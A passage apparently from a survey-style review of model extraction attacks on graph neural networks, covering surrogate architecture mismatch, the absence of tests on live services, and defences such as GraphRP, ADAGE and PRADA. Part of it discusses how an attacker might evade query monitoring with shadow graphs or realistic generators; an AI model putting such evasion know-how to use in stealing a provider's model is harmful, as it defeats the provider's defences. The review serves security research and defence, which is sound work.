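Most of these results use a GCN for both the victim and the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues also tested GAT and GraphSAGE, and report that a mismatch between the victim's and surrogate's architectures reduces fidelity but doesn't prevent the theft. Shen and colleagues had earlier found that such a mismatch had only small effects on PubMed when the victim returned embeddings or probabilities.

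### Evidence from live services

None of the attacks on graph models described here targeted a commercial service. The researchers ran the victim models themselves and decided what inputs the models would accept and what outputs they would return. The experiments therefore show what a service would reveal if it worked the same way, but not how many services do.

Zhao and colleagues write that cloud providers now offer trained GNNs through public interfaces, but do not name any. Their examples of harm, a stolen fraud-detection model and a stolen pharmaceutical model, are hypothetical.

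In an earlier survey with the same first author, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao and colleagues describe commercial machine-learning services more generally. They explain that Amazon, Google and Microsoft let customers train models or use existing ones, usually for a fee per query. The provider can monitor queries, add noise to the answers or restrict access.

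This general description omits the details that matter most for random graphs: whether the interface accepts uploaded features and edges, whether it checks that feature values are permitted, and whether it returns probabilities or only a label.

The survey does mention cases from outside graph learning. Researchers imitated GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, with few resources. Zhao and colleagues also cite a 35-million-dollar voice fraud in the United Arab Emirates as an example of what extracted models make possible. But criminals can imitate a voice from recordings without stealing anyone's model, so the fraud is weak evidence for extraction in general and no evidence for the theft of graph models.

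### Whether monitoring catches synthetic queries

A provider that accepts uploaded graphs could look for queries unlike those of ordinary customers. A dense random graph should stand out more than a piece of a real network. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (Wen, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a defence called GraphRP, which is based on the assumption that an attacker's queries differ from the private training data.

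GraphRP compares the structure of each uploaded graph with patterns it has learned from normal graphs, and computes a number α between 0 and 1. The model answers as usual when α is near 0, but when α is near 1, GraphRP adds learned distortions inside every layer so that the attacker trains a surrogate model on misleading answers. Wen and colleagues report that surrogates were up to 17 percent less accurate than under earlier defences. They study graph classification, in which the model gives one label to a whole graph.

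If the assumption holds, GraphRP should disturb random graphs more than real ones. An attacker might then pass as an ordinary customer by using a shadow graph from the same domain or a generator that produces realistic structure. Another defence, ADAGE, tracks how diverse a customer's queries are across sessions and blocks suspicious patterns, according to Wen and colleagues. It could catch an attacker's queries just as easily when they use real data, because attacks such as CEGA deliberately spread their queries over different kinds of nodes.

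Zhao and colleagues adapted PRADA, which detects attacks on image models by examining the distances between queries. It left the victim's accuracy intact on CiteSeer and PubMed, but cut accuracy from 79.4 to 40.2 percent on Cora and from about 43 to 19.7 percent on RomanEmpire. These figures measure the harm to ordinary users but do not measure whether PRADA flags synthetic queries more often than real ones. On Cora it evidently spoils the answers for many real papers, so even a high detection rate for synthetic queries would not prove that it can distinguish them from real ones.
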